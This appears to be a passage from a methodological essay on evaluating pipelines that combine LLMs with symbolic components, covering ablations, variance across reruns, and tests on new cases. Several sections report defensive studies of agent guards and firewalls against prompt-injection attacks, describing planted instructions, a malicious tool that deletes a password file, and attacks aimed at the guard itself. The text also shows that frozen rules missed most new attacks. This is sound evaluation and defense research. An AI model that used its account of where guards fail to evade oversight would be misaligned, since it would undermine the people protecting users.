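How much the LLM appears to contribute also depends on the strength of the symbolic baseline. VerIbmc solves 189 problems with its symbolic parts alone and 285 with Llama and tree of thoughts added, a gain of 96. But CPAchecker, an established verifier that uses no LLM, solved 282 on the same hardware, only three fewer than the pipeline with Llama.

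### Parts that cover for each other

The most common ablation removes one part at a time, which can be badly misleading when two parts do the same work. If the shop has two equally good LLM judges and either can block a request, removing one may change nothing. A developer who tests each removal separately could conclude that both are useless and delete both. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this effect in a workflow where every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent does not reduce performance, because its clone still does the same work.

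VerIbmc contains a similar overlap. The following counts leave out the proofs that need unlimited integers.

| LLM | Verifier alone | With symbolic search | With LLM | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 111 | 186 | 414 | 414 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 111 | 186 | 294 | 330 |

Adding the symbolic search to the bare verifier solves 75 more problems. Removing the search from the pipeline with GPT-OSS-120B doesn't reduce the number of problems solved, because GPT-OSS-120B can find enough invariants itself to make up for the missing search. That result alone would wrongly suggest that the search is worthless. Llama compensates less well, and the pipeline with Llama solves 36 fewer problems without the search.

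Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide the credit. They average the gain from adding a part over every order in which someone could assemble the pipeline. With two parts, there are only two orders. For symbolic search with GPT-OSS-120B, the value is

½ × [(186 − 111) + (414 − 414)] = 37.5 problems

By the same calculation, the LLM accounts for 265.5 problems. Together, the LLM and the search account for all 303 problems that the full pipeline solves beyond those solved by the verifier alone. With Llama, the search accounts for 55.5 problems and the LLM for 163.5, so the value of a symbolic component depends on which LLM it is paired with.

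Computing Shapley values requires testing every combination of components, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tested all 16 combinations of four agent modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components and found that the interference between them reversed when the model changed from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The results of an ablation on one model may therefore be misleading for another.

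A single average also hides how the effect of VerIbmc's symbolic search depends on the LLM. A company deciding whether to keep the search would learn more from the table than from the average of 37.5. With GPT-OSS-120B, the search won't prove more programs, although it will settle some without an LLM call.

The comparison is flawed because the versions without symbolic search also lack the full pipeline's filtering, which splits each LLM proposal into pieces and keeps those that the verifier can prove. The LLM-only version accepts or rejects each proposal as a whole, so it would have rejected the useful part of the earlier example along with the false statement y = 0. The 36 problems that Llama gains could come from the search, the filtering, or both. Testing a version with filtering but no search would separate the two effects.

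Another of the paper's experiments has a better control. Pirzada and colleagues added GPT-OSS-120B as a second LLM to correct the proposals of the first. This raised the total for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 352 to 416. The improvement came from the stronger model rather than the two-step design, since GPT-OSS-120B's total went from 428 to 427 when it corrected its own proposals.

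### When random choices do as well

VerIbmc's experiments don't include a random proposer. A well-known comparison of this kind comes from competition mathematics. It is only an analogy for safety pipelines, but the division of labor is the same.

Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs for these problems often need an auxiliary point that the problem doesn't mention, such as the midpoint of a line segment. A language model suggested these points, and a symbolic engine worked out what followed from them.

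In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with random choices. They also built HAGeo, which uses simple rules to favor promising points, such as those where three lines meet. They tested the methods on the same 30 problems and on a new set of 409.

| Method | 30 Olympiad problems | 409 problems |
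|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine without added points | 15 | not reported |
| AlphaGeometry | 24 | 177 |
| Random points | 25 | 204 |
| HAGeo | 28 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry's score is 24 here because Duan and colleagues found that one of its 25 proofs relied on an unproven assumption that three points lie on a line. The language model appears to help the engine solve nine more problems than it solves alone, but adding random points instead helps it solve ten more. The first comparison therefore mostly measures the value of adding any points at all.

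The swap also changed the engine. The random points ran on HAGeo's engine, which is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and can handle two definitions of the same point. A fair test would run the language model and the random chooser on the same engine with the same number of attempts. AlphaGeometry's developers had tried fixed rules for adding points and solved only 18 problems, so their language model beat one simple alternative. On the larger set, the random method's lead came entirely from easier problems. The random method and AlphaGeometry each solved 15 of the 136 problems rated 4 or higher out of 7 for difficulty.

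The result provides little evidence about current LLMs. AlphaGeometry2, the 2025 successor, uses several language models and solved all 30 problems. In safety pipelines, likewise, a high score from an LLM and a checker together doesn't prove that the LLM chose well.

Comparisons in other fields have had mixed results. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), an LLM helped redesign neural networks by choosing which part to replace and what to put there. Making both choices at random raised accuracy from 29.98% to 35.58%, although the LLM still set the details of each new part. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026), the best search without an LLM solved 22 benchmark problems, while a search guided by an LLM solved 30. The LLM alone often solved none, so testing either the LLM or the search alone would not have predicted how well they worked together.

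*LLM-ACES* (2026) tested its LLM against a stronger replacement than random choice. The LLM picks the mathematical operations that a search program may use to find equations for a physical system. The replacement was a program that learned from the results which operations worked well, with the same search procedure and computing budget. This program did not recover the LLM's gains. That is better evidence for the LLM than beating random choice would be, because the replacement could also improve during the search.

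### A guard that stops every attack and nearly all the work

In security pipelines, the choice of measure can reverse the result of an ablation. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a guard for agents that write and repair software. The guard intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open or delete a file or send data. Sixty fixed rules allow common harmless calls. An LLM judges the calls the rules don't cover, and a cache reuses the LLM's decisions during the same task.

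One attack gives the agent a tool whose stated purpose is to check whether a code change is well formed. The tool does this, but it also tries to delete a system file that holds passwords. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion and lets the agent finish its task. To measure the LLM's contribution, Joos and Pradel replaced the LLM with a static policy that denies every call outside the 60 rules.

| Measure | No guard | AgentBouncer | Rules alone, denying the rest |
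|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.41% | 10.59% | 0% |
| Tasks solved when there is no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% | 8.24% |
| Harmless tool calls with a wrongly blocked action | none | 3.42% | 45.71% |
| Harmless tool calls that failed because of the guard | none | 0.25% | 13.91% |

Without the guard's LLM, the agent couldn't save changes to any file. It still got 8.24% of tasks right because the benchmark accepts a proposed code change that the agent never applied. When Joos and Pradel counted only tasks in which the agent edited the source code, the task success rate fell to zero. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would miss this and conclude that the LLM makes the guard worse.

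The zero attack success rate may also overstate the static policy's security, since an agent that can't work may give up before it reaches an attack. This happened with another guard in the same study, which used an LLM to judge whole tool calls. It refused most of them, so the agent in the password example never reached the malicious tool. That guard's attack success rate was 11.47%, almost as low as AgentBouncer's, but its agent solved only 1.18% of tasks when there was no attack, so having an LLM in the pipeline is not enough by itself.

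We can infer from the table what the opposite default, allowing every call the rules don't cover, would do. Because all 60 rules only permit calls, it would be much like having no guard, and nearly every attack would succeed. The LLM is useful because it avoids both extremes.

The LLM's share of decisions does not reflect this. On tasks without an attack, the guard made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, of which the LLM made 7.8. The rules settled 96.69% and the cache almost all the rest. The LLM's few decisions included whether the agent could write to the files it had to repair, but the coverage formula would assign the LLM almost no influence because it weighs every case equally.

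Joos and Pradel also replayed the recorded system calls and estimated that, without the rules and the cache, the LLM would have to make 28,164 decisions per task, which would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13. With the rules and the cache, its decisions take 25 seconds and cost less than a cent. The symbolic part therefore makes the guard fast and cheap enough to use, which neither the attack success rate nor the share of solved tasks measures.

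In another experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replaced the models used for both the judge and the agent. The attack success rate fell to 7.65%, and the agent solved 87.06% of tasks without an attack. This supports the claim that the design works with more than one model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek is a better judge, because the agent's model changed too.

### When every version contains an LLM

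Some pipelines have no useful symbolic-only version. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) tests one that decides whether a patient may join a medical trial. An LLM translates the patient's notes and the trial's entry criteria into logic, and a solver checks whether the resulting statements can all be true together. The solver can't read the notes, so every version in the ablation keeps an LLM. The table gives the average accuracy of three LLMs on 200 patient–trial pairs from each of three years.

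| Version | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM answers directly | 64.5% | 65.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| LLM reasons in a structured form, without a solver | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| LLM translates, solver decides | 70.3% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| The same, with an extra LLM step that infers missing facts | 69.1% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 72.8% |

The largest gain, about seven points, comes with the solver, but the LLM still matters because the solver depends on its translations. If the LLM left out every fact about the patient, nothing would contradict the criteria, and the solver would tend to answer "eligible" every time. That would score 50%, because half of the patients in each set were eligible. The translations raise the pipeline's score from about 50% to 72%.

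The direct-answer version tests the LLM on a different task from the one it does in the pipeline. Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the lowest accuracy of the three LLMs when it answered the 2023 questions directly (55.0%) and the highest when it translated for the solver (76.0%). The three translation scores were close, so Olmo may not be the best translator, but a developer who chose a model by its direct answers would have rejected it without good reason.

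Accuracy also hides a change in the kind of error. On the 2023 set, the LLMs answering directly correctly classified 91.3% of eligible patients but only 24.7% of ineligible ones. The full pipeline correctly classified 75.7% of each group. A clinic with plenty of staff to review candidates might prefer the LLMs alone, because they miss fewer people who could benefit from a trial.

The extra LLM step infers facts that the notes only imply, such as a low score on a standard disability scale for a patient who walks independently and does the shopping. On average, this step raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about seven correct answers out of 1,800, but in 2021 it lowered accuracy. Differences this small can be noise. In an ablation with 20 episodes per version in *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks* (Ali, Saglain and colleagues, 2025),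 the success rate was even higher when an LLM inferred the task (85%) than when the controller received the correct task (70%).

The inference step looks more useful on cases that need it. Qu and colleagues took cases that the pipeline had answered correctly both with and without the step, then used an LLM to weaken the evidence in the notes without changing the right answer. Accuracy fell to 91.5% without the step and 98.0% with it. Most of the difference came from ineligible patients. The pipeline wrongly accepted 15 of them without the step and two with it. As with VerIbmc, the average over all cases had made the LLM's contribution look smaller. However, the edited notes may not resemble the gaps in real medical records.

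## Repeated runs and the variance they reveal

A gain as small as the 0.4 percentage points in Qu and colleagues' trial-matching pipeline means little unless the tester knows how much the score varies between runs of the same pipeline. The tester can measure this variation by running the same cases several times, and well-planned repeats can also trace it to one part of the pipeline.

### Variation between cases and between runs

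An end-to-end score can change because the LLM handles the same case differently on another run, or because the tester happens to pick easier or harder cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard statistical identity:

total variance = variance between cases + variance between runs

If a pipeline passes case i with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p, the identity becomes

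p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose the refund shop has 100 test cases and its pipeline passes each one with probability 0.5. The cases are equally hard, so all the variance comes from the runs. The number of passes has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a single run's score is typically about 5 points from the average. If the shop records the LLM's answers once and replays them ten times, it gets the same score each time and a standard deviation of zero, even though that score could easily be 45% or 56%. Ten fresh runs would show this variation, and their mean would have a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

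Now suppose the pipeline always passes 50 of the cases and always fails the other 50. Even fresh runs would give 50% every time, but a new set of 100 cases from the same source could still shift the score by about 5 points. Wang gives a similar example with true/false questions. If one model always gets 50 out of 100 right and another always gets 52, the second is not reliably better, even though neither model's answers vary.

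With N cases and K fresh runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√[(variance between cases + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ N]

Extra runs therefore shrink only one of the two terms. Comparing two versions of a pipeline on the same cases reduces the other, because a hard case tends to lower both scores. Wang estimates that two models tested on a benchmark of 164 coding problems must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when the tester compares only their overall scores from one run. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

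Prompt wording also causes variation, which rerunning the same prompt cannot reveal. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore adds separate terms for prompt wording and for how wording interacts with the test item, the temperature and the model. For the refund shop's judge, this would mean testing several equivalent versions of its instructions.

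### Sixty thousand coding attempts

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary from run to run. They tested the agents on 500 problems from real software projects and checked each repair with automated tests. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the code that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts.

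For each combination, the best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once after it could easily see a gain of two or three points even if the change had no effect.

One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the results on different tasks vary independently, this implies a between-run variance of about 0.11 per task (500 × 0.015²). The total variance in Wang's identity is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so roughly half comes from runs and half from differences between tasks. As an estimate of performance on other tasks of the same kind, a single run has a standard error of 2.1 points, and averaging ten runs reduces it only to 1.6 points.

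Detecting small improvements takes many repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on a 500-task test with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester needs nine runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, and 36 for a gain of one point. Safety tests are often smaller. With 100 tasks of similar difficulty, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, so detecting the two-point gain would take about 45 runs of each version.

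### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature zero as at the model's recommended setting, though ten runs are too few to show that it increased. The change also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate with the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable tests may therefore be testing an agent that performs differently from the one customers will use.

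Two runs of the same model can differ even at temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely token at each step. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how a server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most likely. Every later token then depends on that choice. In one example, two such runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

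LLMs that give short verdicts also vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and at temperature 0 its verdicts still varied on 7 of 29 questions.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested refusals, which are closer to the job of the refund shop's judge. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. Another LLM labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. At temperature zero, the figure was 5% to 12% across five responses. The labeling LLM caused some of this variation. Larsen attributes at least 9 of one model's 81 label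 changes at temperature zero to the labeling LLM alone.

The instability was concentrated in ambiguous requests. Among 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses to a request had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The requests that rules leave to an LLM judge are often ambiguous too, so its verdicts may vary more in the pipeline than on a general test set.

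Some LLM components vary very little between runs, even when the developer can't control temperature. GPT-5 doesn't let users set temperature, but in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), about 96% of the test cases it wrote for formal specifications were valid in each of three runs. Despite this stable overall rate, the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

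### Success at least once and success every time

For someone who uses a pipeline repeatedly, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) has a stricter counterpart, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If a tester runs a case m times and it passes c times, the estimates for that case are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. The tester then averages over all cases. For example, a case that passes 7 of 10 runs has a pass@5 of 100%, because any five runs include a success, and a pass^5 of 21/252, or 8%.

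The DeepSWE-preview agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the five-attempt figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The differences reflect uneven task difficulty, which also limited the value of retries for GPT-4.1.

The right measure depends on the LLM's job. If a sound checker screens an LLM's proposals and the pipeline allows five attempts, pass@5 gives the completion rate. An LLM judge that must stop an attacker needs a high pass^k, because the attacker can retry and needs to succeed only once. A judge that blocks each attack with probability 0.9 blocks five independent attempts in a row only 59% of the time.

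Neither measure fits a translator that runs once, before any customers arrive. The shop uses the rule from that single translation for months. Running the finished pipeline ten times with the same saved rule doesn't measure how often the LLM would have written a bad one, so the tester has to repeat the translation itself.

### An accidental placebo test

An experiment in *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) shows how run-to-run variation can be mistaken for the effect of a component. The paper's pipeline suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. A deterministic search produces a list of candidates, and an LLM agent called the Diagnostician reorders them. Three more agents then comment on the result but cannot change the order of the list. The Verifier questions the top diagnosis, the Interrogator suggests what to test for next, and the Narrator writes a summary.

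Chen removed each of them in turn and reran the pipeline on 624 patients, with lists of 10 and 30 candidates. The table gives the change in the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first.

| Agent removed | 10 candidates | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 points | −1.76 points |
| Narrator | +2.40 points | +0.80 points |
| Interrogator | +0.80 points | +0.16 points |

Every entry would have been zero if the Diagnostician had given the same answers each time. But each rerun called the Diagnostician again, at a temperature of 0.3, and its new answers changed the results. The differences therefore reflect variation between runs, not the effect of removing a component. A reader who didn't know how the pipeline was built could wrongly conclude that the Narrator makes diagnoses worse and the Verifier makes them better.

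The net changes also understate how many patients' outcomes changed. Removing the Verifier with 30 candidates changed the outcome for 57 patients (9%). The net loss was 1.76 percentage points, or 11 patients, so 34 must have lost a correct top diagnosis while 23 gained one.

Chen recommends that researchers who report an ablation also report how much the unchanged pipeline's results vary between runs, and check whether the part they remove can affect the measured result at all. When that part comes late in the pipeline, a tester can also save the earlier outputs and use them in both versions, which removes variation unrelated to the experiment. If Chen had reused the Diagnostician's answers, all six differences would have been exactly zero. Reporting only the best run overstates typical performance. Pirzada and colleagues reported the best of three runs for GPT-OSS-120B, which on average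 will be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean if scores are normally distributed.

The rerun spread also helps separate real differences from noise in Chen's other results. Adding the LLM agents to the deterministic search raised the share of correct top diagnoses from 22.7% to 35.3% across all 1,122 patients, far more than reruns would produce. A different scoring formula without any LLM reached 36.3%, and that one-point lead could easily be noise. But the LLM version led by 43.6% to 27.6% on metabolic diseases and trailed by 27.0% to 53.0% on a set of published case reports, and those gaps are too large to come from reruns. The Diagnostician is strong on metabolic diseases and weak on the case reports, and the overall score averages the two.

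### Tracing the variation to a part

The same technique can measure how much each part contributes to the variation. The tester saves the outputs up to a chosen point in the pipeline, reruns only what comes after it, and compares the spread of the results with that of complete reruns.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents read images and call tools, and an LLM judge decides whether they succeeded. Variation in the judge's decisions affects the agents' scores, even though the judge is part of the test. Ma, Feng and colleagues ran two agents three times from start to finish, then had the judge score one fixed set of recordings three times.

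| Standard deviation of the success rate | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reruns | 1.21 points | 0.70 points |
| Judge alone, on fixed recordings | 0.95 points | 0.79 points |

If the judge and the agent vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance. For GPT-5.4, the judge would account for about 62% of the total (0.95² ÷ 1.21²), so most of the agent's apparent instability would come from the scoring. For Kimi, the same calculation gives the judge 127% of the total, which is impossible. Three runs are too few to separate the two variances. With normally distributed scores, a standard deviation of 0.70 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.4.

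Rerunning the same judge also can't reveal an error it makes every time. Ma and colleagues had three different LLMs score the same recordings, and Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate ranged from 48.8% to 58.5% depending on the judge. That gap is about ten times the spread they found by rerunning a single judge.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the variation in a combined score by component. The benchmark tests coding assistants in 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one rude. The overall score is the average of five ratings from LLM judges and one pass rate from fixed checks, such as running the project's tests. Over five runs with the model GLM-5.1, the overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94.

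The fixed checks make up a sixth of the score but accounted for 60.5% of its variance. The largest contributions from LLM ratings were 18.1% for behavioral mistakes and 16.2% for the quality of the end result. The checks are deterministic, but a scenario passes only if it passes every check, so a small change in the agent's work can turn a pass into a fail. An LLM judge might lower its rating only slightly for the same change. The rule engine in a hybrid pipeline can have a similar effect, turning a slightly different LLM output into a completely different verdict.

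The agent's results on individual cases were less stable than its overall standard deviation of less than one point suggests. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the fixed checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 gave mixed results. The agent's average pass rate was 72.5%, but its pass@5 was 97% and its pass^5 only 47%. Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases, but the 16 mixed cases are half of the benchmark.

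### A hybrid that varied less

Combining an LLM with a symbolic component can make results more stable, as it did in Peer and Stabinger's insurance system. They compared the hybrid with the same LLM deciding claims directly, both at temperature zero. The table gives accuracy and its standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Version | Travel | Electronics | Dental |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, no reasoning mode | 50.98% ± 0.55 | 60.67% ± 0 | 76.09% ± 0 |
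| LLM alone, with reasoning mode | 65.88% ± 1.18 | 73.13% ± 1.9 | 91.5% ± 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 72.94% ± 0 | 74.00% ± 0 | 88.64% ± 0 |

The hybrid's accuracy did not vary, and was close to or better than the reasoning LLM's. The theorem prover accounts for only part of this stability, because the LLM without its reasoning mode was almost as stable, though much less accurate. In the hybrid, the LLM answers short questions about the people and facts in a claim, which it can do consistently without long reasoning, and the prover handles the difficult logic.

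The hybrid was also less sensitive to rewording. When an LLM paraphrased the travel claims, the hybrid's standard deviation rose to 0.15 points and the reasoning LLM's to 1.47. Swapping in four different LLMs gave a standard deviation of 1.07 points for the hybrid and 4.89 for the LLMs alone. But part of the hybrid's consistency across LLMs came from lowering the strongest model's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided 76.5% of claims correctly on its own and 70.59% inside the uncorrected hybrid.

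These figures leave out any variation in the LLM's translations of the insurance policies, because the system reuses one translation for every claim. Consistency also differs from accuracy, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores the two separately. A case that passes a share p of its runs gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the case always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time.

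### What zero failures can prove

Safety tests often end without a single failure, which makes the observed variation zero as well. The true failure rate could still be substantial. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, a formula that Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, use to explain why short tests miss rare failures. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

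p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N when N is large

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Zhang reported 12 safe live runs across four workflows. The bound is 22% for those workflows but 53% for other workflows, because the sample size is then only four.

Repeated runs of one case do not count as new cases because they share whatever makes that case easy or hard. Suppose the refund shop runs ten unsafe requests 30 times each and the pipeline blocks them all. For those ten requests, 300 successes support an average failure rate below 1%. But if the LLM always fails on a fifth of all unsafe requests, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the ten include none of those requests, and then no number of repeats will expose the problem. For unsafe requests in general, the sample size is ten and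 the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%, so a pipeline that blocks every request in one test set may still fail on a new one.

The same reasoning applies when there are some failures. Suppose half the variance comes from differences between cases and half from differences between runs of the same case, as was roughly true for DeepSWE-preview. Running 30 cases ten times each then gives a success rate with a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Running 300 different cases once each takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 2.7 points.

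Repeats are better for finding which cases can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater sent 5,694 risky prompts to the small model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate test. The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But of the 4,923 prompts that produced no unsafe responses in the first test, 790 produced at least one in the second. Some of these may be labeling errors, because an LLM labeled the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200. With 150 responses per prompt, it had many chances to mislabel a safe one.

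Repeating every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a program to predict from the first test which of the apparently safe prompts were most likely to fail later. The 10% it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed. The refund shop could similarly concentrate its repeats on requests that resemble the ones its judge has already got wrong.

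## Whole-system tests on new cases

Repeating a test can't show how a pipeline handles cases unlike those in the test. In *Who Guards the Guard?*, Quincozes, Souza and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid firewall for AI agents on the attacks they had used to build it, and then on new ones. The firewall stopped all of the original attacks but missed more than half of the new ones.

### Four firewalls and two sets of cases

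The firewall sits between an agent and three tools, which read files, inspect web addresses and process tables. An attacker can plant instructions for the agent in a file or table. Quincozes and colleagues compared four conditions. In the first, the agent had no firewall. In the second, fixed rules blocked things like forbidden file types and private network addresses, and removed known suspicious patterns from the tools' output. In the third, an LLM cut each request down to what the task needed and removed instructions from the output. The fourth was the hybrid, which applied the rules and then called the LLM only if a router flagged the content as suspicious. The router also used fixed patterns.

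The development set had 19 attacks and four harmless tasks. Each of six LLMs handled every case twice, which gave 228 attack runs per condition. The team wrote the rules and the router alongside these cases.

The team then froze the code and prompts and wrote 62 new cases. Of these, 42 were attacks (three new variants of each of 14 types) and 20 were harmless tasks that an overly strict filter might damage, such as long reports full of security vocabulary. The scoring program did not use the firewall's own patterns. Four of the LLMs handled each new case three times. The team left the other two out of the main results because the provider's usage limits had cut their runs short.

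| Firewall | Attacks that succeeded in development | New attacks that succeeded | Harmless new tasks preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% (204 of 228) | 100% | 100% |
| Rules alone | 15.8% (36 of 228) | 54.76% | 100% |
| LLM alone | 53.1% (121 of 228) | 50.60% | 92.08% |
| Hybrid | 0% (0 of 228) | 54.76% | 100% |

The hybrid missed 23 of the 42 new attacks, the same 23 that the rules missed. Its router never called the LLM in the 744 runs on new cases. The hybrid's score on these cases therefore does not measure the LLM's performance, and would have been the same with a better model, a worse one or a stub.

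### Whether the LLM did anything in development

The paper doesn't report how many times the LLM was called in the development test, but its other numbers suggest that the LLM made no difference there either. Each case ran 12 times per condition (six LLMs, twice each). If the LLM has no effect, all 12 runs of a case end the same way, so every total is a multiple of 12. The rules alone let 36 attack runs through (three attacks times 12). The LLM alone let 121 through, which isn't a multiple of 12, because its results varied between models and runs. The hybrid's totals are all multiples of 12, including the 120 attack runs in which the attack failed and the legitimate task still succeeded.

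The three attacks that got past the rules were attempts to manipulate the guard itself. The LLM-only firewall stopped attacks of this type in 44% of its runs, and one of the six LLMs did no better overall than having no firewall. For the LLM to have stopped these three attacks in the hybrid, all six models would have had to stop all three both times. The hybrid more likely had extra fixed patterns that matched these cases. This is an inference from totals, and a record of LLM calls would confirm or refute it.

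### Why 228 successes did not help

The 228 attack runs covered only 19 different attacks. With no failures in 19 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 15%, compared with 1.3% for 228 independent cases. But the failure rate on new cases was almost 55%, far above even the looser bound. Chance can't explain this gap, since a firewall that misses almost 55% of attacks would stop all 19 independently chosen attacks only about once in 3.5 million tries.

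The bound failed because it holds only when the test cases are a random sample of the attacks the firewall will face and nobody has adjusted the firewall to fit them. If the refund shop collects 19 forged approvals and keeps adding rules until the firewall blocks them all, it will see no failures on those 19, however many other forgeries would work. A formula based on those results can't correct for this, because they put no limit on how often other kinds of forgery would succeed.

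The 55% figure for new attacks is also imprecise. With 42 cases, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way even if the cases were a random sample. They weren't, because the same team wrote them as variants of 14 types, and another team's attacks might produce a rate well above or below 55%. *Who Guards the Guard?* appeared at an undergraduate-research workshop of a Brazilian security conference, and the team describes its conclusions as evidence about how such firewalls fail, not as a ranking of them.

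### How much the choice of LLM matters

The LLM-only firewall's average attack success rate of 50.60% is not clearly better than the rules' 54.76%, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 38.7% to 62.7%. But its performance worsened much less on new cases. For the four LLMs in both tests, the share of successful attacks rose from 41% to 51%, while for the rules it rose from 16% to 55%. This is probably because the team had written the rules around the development cases, whereas most of an LLM's ability to spot planted instructions comes from its general training.

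The average covers large differences between models.

| LLM used alone on new cases | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs preserved | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.10% | 53 of 60 | 4 of 186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.86% | 48 of 60 | 6 of 186 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.52% | 60 of 60 | 13 of 186 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.90% | 60 of 60 | 10 of 186 |

The two GPT-OSS models had done better in the development test, where 37% of attacks succeeded against them and 45% against the two Llama models. A developer who chose an LLM from those results would have picked from the pair that did worse against the new attacks. However, part of the Llama models' advantage on the new attacks came from stricter filtering, which also damaged 19 of their 120 harmless runs.

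None of these differences affected the hybrid's score, because its router never called any of the models. Sending everything that passed the rules to an LLM would probably have helped, but it's hard to say how much. The rules stopped 19 of the 42 new attacks, so the gain depends on how many of the other 23 the LLMs stopped. The published results for the four models are compatible with an average attack success rate from about 8% to 48% for this setup.

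### When the LLM gives no usable answer

When the LLM ran alone on the new cases, it failed to answer in the required format in 33 of 744 runs (4.4%). The firewall was fail-open, so it let the original content through in those runs. With these errors included, 255 of 504 attack runs succeeded (50.6%). Quincozes and colleagues also report the rate without them, 222 of 471 (47.1%), but treat it only as a diagnostic because a real attacker would benefit from the errors.

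Subtracting one pair of numbers from the other shows that all 33 errors happened in attack runs, and all 33 of those attacks succeeded. The overall error rate of 4.4% therefore combines a rate of 6.5% in attack runs with zero in the 240 harmless ones. If the firewall had blocked content whenever the LLM failed to answer, the attack success rate would have been 44.0% instead of 50.6%, and no harmless task would have been lost. Real outages would also affect harmless requests, so blocking on errors would normally disrupt some harmless tasks. The paper doesn't establish why the errors occurred only in attack runs, but developers can't assume that errors occur at random.

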